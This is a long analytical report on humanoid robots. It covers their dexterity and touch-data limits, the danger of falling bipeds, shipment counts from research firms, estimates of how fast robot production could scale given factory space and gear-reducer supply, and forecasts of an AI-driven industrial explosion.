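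But somebody has to know in advance which directions should be soft, and that changes with every task. Robots can avoid the problem by moving slowly, which is partly why Boston Dynamics' Atlas dances quickly but handles car parts very slowly. Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that position control had gone further than her team expected, but that even an internet-sized supply of position data would probably not be enough. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, sees "no world" in which useful autonomous humanoids control only position.

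Several people who build these robots agree with Brooks that force matters, but they don't share his pessimism. Many newer robots have motors whose electric current closely tracks the force they exert, so the motor doubles as a force sensor. Brooks objects that some of the sensing has to be in the skin, where contact happens. Holson agrees that touch sensors are far behind cameras, and that they are more expensive and more delicate.

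Researchers have begun to collect the missing touch data. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints. Sensors on the robot's fingers record each contact. Agrawal is also training humanoids in simulation to yield on contact. Figure, which Brooks had singled out for relying on video, added touch sensors and palm cameras with Helix 02 a few months after his essay. In a four-minute demonstration, the robot carried out 61 actions in a row, and Figure credits touch and the palm cameras for the finer ones. If touch data is what robots lacked, Brooks was right about the problem but probably too pessimistic about how long it would take to fix.

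### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but thinks the data will take a long time to collect. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an editorial for *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Someone reading 240 words a minute nonstop would read about 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years.

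To learn a movement, a robot needs video paired with the motor commands that produced it, and the web has almost no such data. The largest teleoperated dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which gives a ratio of 100,000 to one. He sees no quick substitute. Simulation works well for walking and flying, but less well for handling objects, which depends on tiny deformations and changes in friction. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from it.

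Goldberg proposes putting robots to work now on narrower jobs by combining learned models with conventional engineering, which divides the work into modules, such as path planning, that engineers can test separately. The robots then earn money while collecting data that helps them learn related skills. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years as its machines sorted more than 100 million packages, and it used that data to move from sorting packages to stacking them. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person steps in. The plan is sensible, but as Goldberg recognises, 22 years of parcel-sorting data has much less variety than a general-purpose robot needs.

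The ratio is a shaky basis for a forecast because it measures how much data language models had. A robot may need far less, especially since a VLA usually starts from a model that has already learned from the web. Robot data has also grown quickly. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours in November 2025, or about 31 years, and declared that robotics was no longer limited by data. Five months later the company had more than half a million hours, or about 57 years. Dividing by 57 cuts the ratio from 100,000 to one to about 1,750 to one.

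Generalist's recordings come from people wearing devices as they work, so Goldberg could fairly object that they aren't robot data. The devices include pincers that capture the wearer's small movements and a view of the task. But wearers can feel the objects they handle, which teleoperators mostly can't, and Generalist says this makes their movements faster and more fluid. GEN-1 learned from these recordings before it had seen any robot data, so its results are good evidence that a robot can learn a great deal from people. Plain video is accumulating even faster. At its present rate, Figure's collection would reach 100,000 years in just under half a century. Nobody knows whether robots need that much, or whether any amount of video can make up for the missing sense of touch.

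### Crude hands and redesigned work

Human hands may also be the wrong standard. Binder points to the split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. Amputees have used it to farm and weld. He argues that a capable controller can do a lot with a simple tool, and he expects future AI to have more than enough intelligence and patience to do so.

The comparison is slightly too favorable to robots, because a person wearing a hook still feels the pull of the cable and the load on the arm. Remote control is stronger evidence for Binder's argument. If a teleoperator can finish a chore by watching a screen, without feeling anything, then the cameras supply enough information for that chore, at least for a controller as good as a person. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" with a human brain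 in charge. Brooks and Binder can both be right, because Brooks is writing about the training methods of 2025 and Binder about future AGI.

Binder adds that production needs so much dexterity today because people designed it around workers with hands. A factory built for machines could present each part in a way that is easy for them to handle. Brooks himself gives the example of companies that ship goods to homes, which didn't need a better robot hand because they moved towards soft packages that suction cups can grab easily, while the cups changed to suit the packages.

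Redesign works best in new factories and warehouses. It helps much less with fixing pipes under an old sink or getting a patient out of bed. Goldberg expects the skilled trades to need people for a very long time. This difference matters because the growth forecasts rest mainly on factories, mines and construction. A robot without the dexterity to peel an orange could still help build other robots. Even Brooks expects plenty of useful robots within fifteen years. He thinks many will have wheels, two-fingered grippers or suction cups, and that people will still call them humanoids.

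### Why a falling humanoid is dangerous

Cutting the power, the usual way to make a machine safe, makes a two-legged robot fall over, because it stands only as long as its motors keep correcting its balance. A robot on a wide wheeled base stays upright without power. The further a two-legged robot leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. Once a fall is under way, the lean multiplies by about 2.7 every √(h/g) seconds, where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a centre of mass one metre up, that is 0.32 seconds, so a small lean grows tenfold in about three-quarters of a second.

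A humanoid robot can also endanger people when it tries to keep its balance. People have springy tendons that store and return energy with each step, but Brooks explains that most humanoids are stiff and rely on powerful motors. When the robot stumbles, the motors use a burst of energy to swing a leg into place. If the foot lands well, the legs push against the ground and get rid of the extra energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If it doesn't, the robot falls with its metal legs still accelerating, and they can seriously injure anyone in the way.

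Brooks warns the many people who have felt safe standing beside a small humanoid not to assume the same of a large one. If every length grows by a factor s, volume and therefore mass grow by s³. A robot 1.5 times as tall has about 3.4 times the mass, and one twice as tall has eight times the mass. He reasons that the robot twice as tall needs about eight times as much energy to keep its balance. It probably needs even more, because a leg's strength grows only with its cross-section, by s², so the larger robot must have proportionally thicker legs.

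Doubling a robot's size in every dimension multiplies its mass by eight, so its limbs carry eight times the kinetic energy (½mv²) at the same speed. A fall releases sixteen times the energy, because that energy is about mgh and the height of the centre of mass, h, also doubles. A robot 90 centimetres tall that weighs 20 kilograms, with its centre of mass halfway up, releases about 90 joules if it falls flat. An exact copy at twice the size would weigh 160 kilograms and release about 1,400 joules. Designers can use lighter parts to make the larger robot weigh less, so these figures illustrate the effect of size and don't measure any particular robot.

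Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size robot while it walks. He notes that companies' videos rarely show anyone closer unless there is a big table in between. He was once much too close to Agility Robotics' Digit when it fell, and he hasn't gone near a walking humanoid since. He predicts that no regulator will certify two-legged robots to share space with people until somebody invents a safer way for them to walk.

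In a reply under his essay, someone apparently from Agility accepts part of this. The writer says that Digit can work behind a barrier for now, as other industrial robots do, while experts extend the safety standards to humanoids. Digit's designers have replaced its fibreglass springs with motors that imitate springiness. The writer also calls 24 months a "conservative" estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure in an industrial setting, which would mean late 2027. Brooks told the writer not to expect one that soon. Digit's main danger is falling, and in March 2026 Agility's Jonathan Hurst said it still couldn't reliably handle every staircase or door.

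Other makers give very different dates for home robots. The head of Boston Dynamics expects them in perhaps five to ten years, according to Robots and Startups. Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*. Homes have no barriers to separate robots from people, who may include toddlers.

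Holson would rather put arms and a head on a wheeled base, which can't climb stairs but avoids most of the danger of falling. He suspects that makers of walking robots plan instead to make them so valuable that society tolerates the risk, as it does with cars. That risk would be harder to accept as the number of robots grew. If a million humanoids each walked for four hours a day and fell once in every 10,000 hours of walking, there would be 400 falls a day.

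## How many robots are in use, and how fast could production grow?

Factories around the world use about five million industrial robots, and households buy more than 30 million robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoids are still rare. Their makers shipped roughly 13,000 to 18,000 in 2025 and 19,000 to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, and most buyers wanted them for research, shows or collecting training data. If robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work, demand would exceed production. Estimates of how many humanoids manufacturers could be making each year within a few years range from about 1.5 million to a billion.

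### Robots already at work

The most complete counts come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry trade body. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number of industrial robots in use rose by 9 per cent in 2025 and has more than doubled in seven years. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, 354,000 of them in China. The United States came second with almost 38,500. IFR expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which is growth of less than 8 per cent a year.

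Even in the most automated countries, manufacturing still has far more employees than robots. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) gives a world average of 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees. South Korea has the highest ratio, at 1,066 per 10,000, or about one robot for every nine employees.

IFR uses the term "service robots" for most robots outside manufacturing. Companies bought almost 250,000 of them in 2025, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), and nearly half of those move goods around warehouses and other sites. Hospitals bought 8,400 surgical robots. Consumers bought 34.2 million robots, 37 per cent more than the year before. These figures cover only the 238 suppliers in IFR's sample, so the true totals are probably higher. Many robots therefore already work outside factories, but hardly any are general-purpose.

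### Why humanoid counts differ

Three research firms published counts of humanoids for the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), and Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). The totals are fairly close, but the firms disagree about who made the robots. The table compares their figures for the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, both Chinese. IDC's figures for these makers come from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026).

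| Count by | All humanoids | AgiBot | Unitree | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 |
| Counterpoint Research | 22,000 | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |

IDC found the fewest Unitree robots but more than twice as many robots from smaller makers as either of the other firms did. It may define humanoids more broadly, since *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) describes a market that seems to include machines only partly human in form.

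Whether short robots are counted makes a bigger difference. IFR counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025, compared with IDC's 18,000, because it left out robots under 140 centimetres tall and those meant for research or entertainment. AgiBot alone shipped about 5,200 humanoids that year, but CGTN (2026) reports that only 1,300 were full-size. The lower figure is therefore more relevant to readers who think of a humanoid as a machine that could take over an adult's job.

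A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). That is more than any of the three research firms found worldwide.

The firms do agree that shipments are growing very fast and that China dominates. IDC's annual and half-yearly figures imply shipments of about 4,700 humanoids in the first half of 2025, 13,300 in the second half and 25,000, nearly twice as many, in the first half of 2026. By IDC's count, Chinese companies made 95 per cent of the humanoids and Chinese customers bought 78 per cent, so Chinese companies sold at least 17 per cent of the world's humanoids abroad.

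### Who buys humanoids

Research and education, performances, and government centres that collect training data accounted for 69 per cent of the humanoids in IDC's count, down from 83.8 per cent in 2025. Counterpoint Research, which uses different categories, puts entertainment, research and data collection at a little over 60 per cent, guiding and serving customers at 19 per cent, manufacturing at 13 per cent and warehouses at 5 per cent.

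By that count, factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while factories install that many conventional robots every two and a half days. The industrial share is growing, but many of those humanoids are in pilot projects. IFR notes that most current uses are specialised and often need a teleoperator.

Some of the demand also depends on how much buyers expect the robots to improve. The centres that buy robots to collect training data are making a sensible investment if the models improve enough to attract other customers. If the models don't, the centres will eventually have all the robots they need.

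Households have begun to buy humanoids too, but mostly small, cheap ones that makers sell online for teaching children or keeping people company. We can't infer much from these sales about demand for a robot that can do the washing.

### What companies promised and what they shipped

AgiBot has the highest output and one of the boldest targets. It told China Daily that its first 5,000 robots took more than two years to produce, and the next 10,000 only six months. The company expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 in 2026, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Counterpoint Research puts its shipments in the first half at 9,700, so AgiBot would have to ship at least three times as many in the second half to reach its target. Counterpoint expects all companies combined to ship only a little over 50,000 that year.

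Zhan Kun, who heads AgiBot's supply chain, said the company was held back less by manufacturing capacity than by the difficulty of finding enough jobs in which robots pay for themselves. In June, eight of its robots loaded and unloaded parts on a tablet production line around the clock for six days. AgiBot says the first workstation of this kind took about four months to set up, and that copies take one or two weeks. If that holds at other factories, sales could grow quickly once the company has found a job in which robots pay for themselves.

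Unitree makes a profit from existing customers. Most of its humanoids are G1s, which sell well for research and education. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, sells mainly to car and electronics factories. It delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and has since raised its 2026 target for its industrial model from 2,000–3,000 units to 5,000.

American companies are far behind in the number of robots shipped. The research firm Omdia estimates that Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025 (cited in Fortune, 2026). In March 2025, Figure had announced a production line that could build up to 12,000 a year. 1X began taking orders for its home robot in October 2025 and promised the first deliveries for 2026. Leju Robotics came fifth in Counterpoint Research's ranking for the first half of 2026 with 650 robots, so by that count Figure, Tesla and 1X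 each shipped fewer than 650. The count may miss robots that companies kept for their own use.

Tesla has the widest gap between plans and deliveries. In October 2026 it announced that production of Optimus had begun on a line in Fremont, California, designed for a million robots a year. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) notes that Tesla disclosed no output, orders or revenue for the robot. Musk said the line would need at least another year to reach 20,000 a week. At that rate Tesla would make more humanoids in a week than the world made in 2025. Musk said Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the slowest part to arrive limits how fast Tesla can build it. Tesla plans to keep the first 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and produce training data.

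Tesla has delayed deliveries of its Optimus robot to outside companies until about the end of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, lists the robot's hands, durability and AI as the reasons. Musk had earlier expected to be selling Optimus to the public by then.

Tesla's vehicles show how far output can fall short of a factory's capacity. Its Texas factory can make more than 125,000 Cybertrucks and more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, or over 62,500 combined per quarter. Tesla (2026) reported making 7,004 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y in the third quarter, about a ninth of that capacity.

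### The precedent of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the clearest case so far of AI-driven machines working among the public. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had about 2,500 cars in November 2025. Remote staff still advise the cars in situations their software can't handle.

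Tesla started later and still relies mostly on human drivers. It put the Cybercab into service in Austin on 3 September 2026 (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). By the end of that month, its taxis had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver, after roughly eightfold growth in a single quarter. But 1.74 million customers subscribe to the version of Tesla's driving software that needs a person at the wheel, ready to take over. Subscribers in Europe alone have driven more than 160 million kilometres with it, about 50 times the driverless total.

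Regulators also take time. The American road safety agency sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the Cybercab meets federal standards. Tesla asked for more time to answer and got 30 days.

Waymo took sixteen years to reach 2,500 cars because it had to make its software reliable enough to work without a driver, and then persuade one city or state after another to accept it. Vehicles weren't scarce, since the car industry makes about 90 million a year. A robot that stacks boxes behind a fence should be easier to deploy, because a mistake there does less harm and the owner controls the site. A humanoid that works around toddlers may need the same slow approval as Waymo's taxis.

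### Where current trends lead

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots the world makes and how fast production has been growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
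| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in six years. Denain and Rivière extend the trend to roughly 75 million humanoids a year by 2031, but they don't take the figure seriously as a forecast. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most of today's buyers don't need the robots to do useful work. Denain and Rivière consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable, because customers already use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers have cut the price of a four-legged robot to as little as $1,600, less than a tenth of what Boston Dynamics charges.

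Market researchers expect humanoid shipments to grow more slowly than they have recently, though forecasts keep rising. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicted more than 510,000 shipments in 2030. By September IDC had raised this to more than 750,000, which would require shipments to double about every eleven months from 2025. Omdia thinks annual shipments could pass a million in the early 2030s.

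Berg Insight expects annual shipments of humanoid robots to reach 26 million by 2040. AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026) gives the forecast's starting point as 16,000 in 2026, but other firms had already counted more than that by June. At the forecast's growth rate of 63.7 per cent a year, shipments would take fifteen years to reach 26 million, so the starting figure is probably for 2025. All these forecasts assume that robots will gradually become more useful, and none covers the possibility that robots learn to do most manual work within a year or two.

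### Growth after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière therefore looked for past demand shocks, sudden large rises in demand like the one that would follow such a breakthrough. For each shock, they compared the factor by which annual production grew each year before and after it. The last column of the table divides the factor after the shock by the factor before it.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
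|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They apply the range of speed-ups from the most comparable cases, 1.4 to 2.2, to robots. A product that doubles every T months multiplies by 2^(12/T) each year. Four-legged robots double every ten months, or multiply by about 2.3 a year. A speed-up of 1.4 raises that to 3.2, or doubling about every seven months, and a speed-up of 2.2 raises it to 5.1, or doubling about every five months.

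For humanoids, Denain and Rivière imagine a shock at the end of 2027. They assume that by then production will be about 200,000 a year and its doubling time will have lengthened to nine months, equivalent to multiplying by 2.5 a year. After the shock, production would multiply by between 3.5 and 5.5 a year, reaching roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

The method is reasonable, but it is least reliable for humanoids. Most of the industries in the table were growing slowly before the shock, so they had plenty of room to speed up. Only American tank production was already more than doubling each year, and its speed-up was 1.7. Governments also directed the wartime industries. They could order a car company to build tanks, and they guaranteed to buy everything it made. On the other hand, a robot that could replace most manual labour would have a far larger market than any of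 these products, so investors would have a strong reason to pay for solving each bottleneck.

### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière look at factories and parts to find out what would limit production in practice. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or six to nine if cost doesn't matter. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after work began on the site. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, although a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Ford converted its three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky. A sudden rise in demand would therefore bring few extra robots in the first year.

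They estimate the floor space from RoboFab, Agility's humanoid factory. It covers 70,000 square feet, and Agility's target is 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume it will manage 60 per cent of that:

6,000 robots ÷ 70,000 square feet ≈ 0.09 robots per square foot per year

10,000,000 robots ÷ 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

That is about the space of 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take an estimated 40,000 workers, and running them would take an estimated 40,000 to 120,000.

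RoboFab makes 150 to 500 robots a year, so the calculation assumes that it will become at least twelve times as productive. At 500 a year, making ten million robots a year would need 1.4 billion square feet of factory space instead of 110 million. Car factories support the lower figure, because they make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year and a humanoid is no bigger than a car. The estimate for workers is less convincing. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière recognise that RoboFab's staffing implies a higher number than their estimate, but they expect larger factories to need fewer people per robot. Even 800,000 workers would be manageable for a country the size of China.

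Parts are a tighter limit. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of them. Batteries, bearings and wiring are also plentiful. The scarcest part is the reducer, a precision gear unit that trades a motor's speed for turning force at a robot's joint. The humanoid in their calculation uses three kinds:

| Reducer | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
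|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that carry heavy loads | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, often for elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for tight spaces such as wrists | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

A humanoid needs all three, so current output could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times production in 2025. The real limit is lower, because this calculation leaves no reducers for the industrial arms and other machines that use them now. Tesla's planned million robots a year would need twice as many planetary reducers as the world makes.

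Denain and Rivière say that complex hands like those of Optimus could triple the number of reducers in each robot, which would raise the count here from 22 to 66. If all 44 extra reducers were of the strain wave type, 12 million of them would be enough for only about 210,000 humanoids. Simple grippers avoid this problem, and Physical Intelligence has shown that they can do a surprising amount.

The limit can be raised. Making reducers requires accuracy to within micrometres but not the clean rooms that chip factories need, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock. With one, they think it could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Supplies of other parts would also have to grow. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure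 a joint's position, are enough for only about 1.25 million humanoids.

Considering both factories and gears, Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if the shock comes at the end of 2027. They find 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Four-legged robots need fewer reducers and could reach 8 to 15 million. Drones could reach 100 to 200 million without hitting hard limits, because workshops can assemble them before anyone builds a large factory. Ukraine's drone producers started in workshops and grew to make more than two million a year.

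### Why Todd's estimate is so much higher

A billion robots a year, perhaps within five years, is the estimate of Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, starts from the metal that goes into cars. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and at 1,500 kilograms each they weigh 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If half the material ended up in robots, the calculation would be:

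135 billion ÷ 80 × 0.5 ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this up to a billion. He points out that car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War, and argues that they could do the same for robots if the profits were large enough.

Todd's estimate shows that the world wouldn't run short of steel, but weight is a poor guide to how many robots a car factory could make. At 0.1 cars per square foot a year, making the world's 90 million cars a year takes about 900 million square feet of factory floor. Using all of that space to make robots at Denain and Rivière's density of 0.09 per square foot would yield about 80 million a year. Todd's figure is ten times higher because he assumes that a factory could make about nine humanoids in place of each car. That might be possible with a much better production line, but Agility's target for RoboFab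 is far lower.

Gears are an even bigger problem. Building a billion humanoids a year would take six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now, and a car factory's presses and paint shops can't make them. Todd acknowledges that some part, such as a sensor, might be the bottleneck, and asks readers who know about manufacturing for help. One reader replied that cars are simple by comparison, and that robots need precise joints and careful calibration, which workers still do largely by hand. The reader expected the move from the laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

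The two estimates differ partly because Denain and Rivière stop three years after the shock, while Todd allows five. If production reached five million at the end of 2030 and then multiplied by 3.5 a year, the slower of Denain and Rivière's two rates after a shock, it would pass 60 million by the end of 2032. That is close to the floor-space estimate of what the world's car factories could make. It is still far short of a billion, and nobody knows whether suppliers could keep up such growth for five years.

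Todd recognises that scaling up production would take much longer without converted car factories. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, so a company that doubled its output every year, as Tesla often did with cars, would need about 17 years.

Both estimates assume almost unlimited demand. Todd expects prices to fall by about 20 per cent each time production doubles, as solar panel prices did. A thousandfold increase in production would then cut the cost of a humanoid from $100,000 to about $10,000. A robot at that price that worked nonstop for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, before maintenance, electricity and computing. He thinks companies would then want around a billion robots a year, provided the robots could replace human workers.

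Prices have fallen more slowly than that so far. According to IDC's data, the average price of a humanoid fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year in which shipments grew more than fivefold. A 20 per cent fall per doubling would have brought it down to about $22,000. The comparison is rough, because the mix of large and small robots also changed.

The estimates differ most on who would do the building. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers would do it. They expect robots that build robots to matter a great deal eventually, but only after the first few waves are in use. Todd assumes that robots help with the work and advanced AI plans and manages it, and guesses that a superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than any in the past. Robots could help by working around the clock to build factories. Replacing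 the people who assemble humanoids would make less difference, because even ten million robots a year would require fairly few assemblers. Robots would help most if they could make reducers and the machine tools that cut them.

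## Could robots that build robots make the economy grow explosively?

If AI and robots could do all the work of making more robots, including the mining, metalworking, construction and power generation behind them, physical production could double in roughly one to two years. Forecasters call this an industrial explosion. Doubling takes about 35 years at the 2 per cent annual growth that the American economy has averaged for more than a century. The forecasters' arithmetic mostly holds up if machines need no human help anywhere in the supply chain, but no supply chain works that way today.

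### Why extra machines stand idle

A factory owner who buys twice as many lathes and hires nobody gets little for the money, because half the lathes have no one to run them. The same goes for a whole country. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a standard formula for this:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (machines and buildings) and A is how productively the economy uses them. If L stays fixed, doubling K multiplies output by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. A second doubling adds another 23 per cent, but the economy then has four times as much capital to maintain as it started with. Eventually the extra output no longer covers the extra upkeep. Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest only replaces things that have worn out.

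If factories could make the workers too, labor and capital could grow together. Doubling both doubles output, so the economy can invest twice as much in the next round, and the returns don't shrink. In standard theory, the richest countries need new ideas to keep growing because they can't manufacture people. An economy that can build its own workforce could grow by building more workers with the technology it already has.

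### Earlier forecasts

This argument predates the current robots. In 2001, Robin Hanson published an estimate that *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists among those consistent with a doubling about every year. Erdil and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as a year in which world output rises at least 30 per cent above its previous peak, and calculated how cheap an AI worker would have to be to cause it. They estimated that enough computing to match a human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, growth in their model passes 30 per cent if the economy invests at least a fifth of its output, which Western countries have often done.

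Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation treats wear as negligible, but their price for computing assumes that chips last three years. Losing a third of the chips every year is not negligible next to growth of 30 per cent. After considering nine objections, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

Other forecasts gave dates, including one from GATE, an Epoch AI model that links investment in chips to automation and then to growth. Its default scenario had the world economy growing by 23 per cent in 2027, a figure that the economists who discuss it in *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics* recall being astonished by. With 2027 a few weeks away, that forecast looks much too early. A miss would be evidence against GATE's assumptions about timing, but it would tell us little about what would happen if full automation did arrive.

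The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects to the theory behind these projections. It argues that they rest on the "AK" growth model, in which output is proportional to capital, so adding capital never brings diminishing returns. That is a fair description. The assumption is wrong for an economy with a fixed number of workers, but it becomes more reasonable when the workers are robots, which are themselves capital. It would fail again if production depended on something else that nobody could make more of.

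History also gives reason for doubt. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in which Besiroglu took part, points out that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed daily life without visibly moving American growth away from 2 per cent. Besiroglu answers that AI could substitute for human labour in general. The precedents would then be weak evidence, because each of those technologies still needed people to run it. They would be much better evidence if AI automates much of the work but not all of it.

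### The AI that the argument needs

Binder assumes AGI, but not superintelligence or any other new technology. He expects AGI to be able to control robots because some remote jobs already require the same skills. It would not have to replace every worker, because his growth rates depend on automating manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities. They would be the same even if people still preferred human doctors or babysitters.

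Language models have recently succeeded at controlling robots, which gives this step some support. But they have trouble with awkward objects, which shows that a model that can reason about a physical task can't necessarily carry it out.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to automate physical work later than cognitive work. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, they argue that physical work will be harder to automate because it is more varied, the data are expensive and physical constraints slow progress. They also expect working robots to spread more slowly than AI models, because a company can run millions of copies of a model as soon as it finishes training it but would need years to build millions of robots.

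### Three stages

During that delay, AI could direct human workers, which is the first of the note's three stages. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and the AI would watch what they did, advise each of them in real time and coordinate whole sites. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output would double as ordinary workers came closer to matching the best ones, triple as firms became as well run as the best firms, and double again as office workers moved to manual jobs. Together, these changes would multiply output by twelve, which they round to ten.

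Ten looks too high. The best firms do well partly because they employ good workers, so multiplying the first two gains counts some of the improvement twice. The third gain faces the reverse of the idle-lathe problem, because twice as many manual workers would have to share the same machines.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers until a set of factories can together make everything they contain, including the robots, though no single robot would make a copy of itself. One plant would make motors, and another would make the machine tools that cut gears for the robots.

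The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build larger things. Small organisms reproduce faster than big ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that robot populations might, at their fastest, double in days or weeks. This is by far the most speculative stage. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can multiply that quickly, but nobody knows how to make machines that do so and can also help with industrial work such as building a steel mill.

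### Two estimates of the first doubling

The number of robots in the world took about six years to double most recently. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take once robots could make robots, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it.

They begin by comparing what factories produce in a year with what the factories themselves are worth. The note says that American manufacturers added $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures must be in trillions. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series for manufacturing gives $2.668 trillion for that year. For capital, CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* lists $2.81 trillion for makers of nondurable goods alone, and its figures for most of the other manufacturing industries bring the total to about $4.7 trillion. All private capital apart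 from housing came to $33.7 trillion, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*, so $5.4 trillion for manufacturing is believable. Because both figures are wrong by the same factor, the result doesn't change:

$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.67 trillion a year ≈ 2 years

At that rate, factories would take two years to produce goods worth as much as themselves. If each new machine immediately helped make more machines, the doubling time would be about 1.4 years (0.693 × 2).

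The comparison ignores wages, which are roughly half of the cost of making physical capital, but Davidson and Hadshar think this would be more than offset because robot factories could run day and night. They also guess that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, bringing it to a year or less. The one-year estimate therefore depends heavily on that guess.

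The comparison also leaves out that much of what factories make is food, medicine and soap, which can't become part of another factory, and that some of the output has to replace worn-out machines. The $5.4 trillion also excludes the capital of the mines and power stations that manufacturers rely on.

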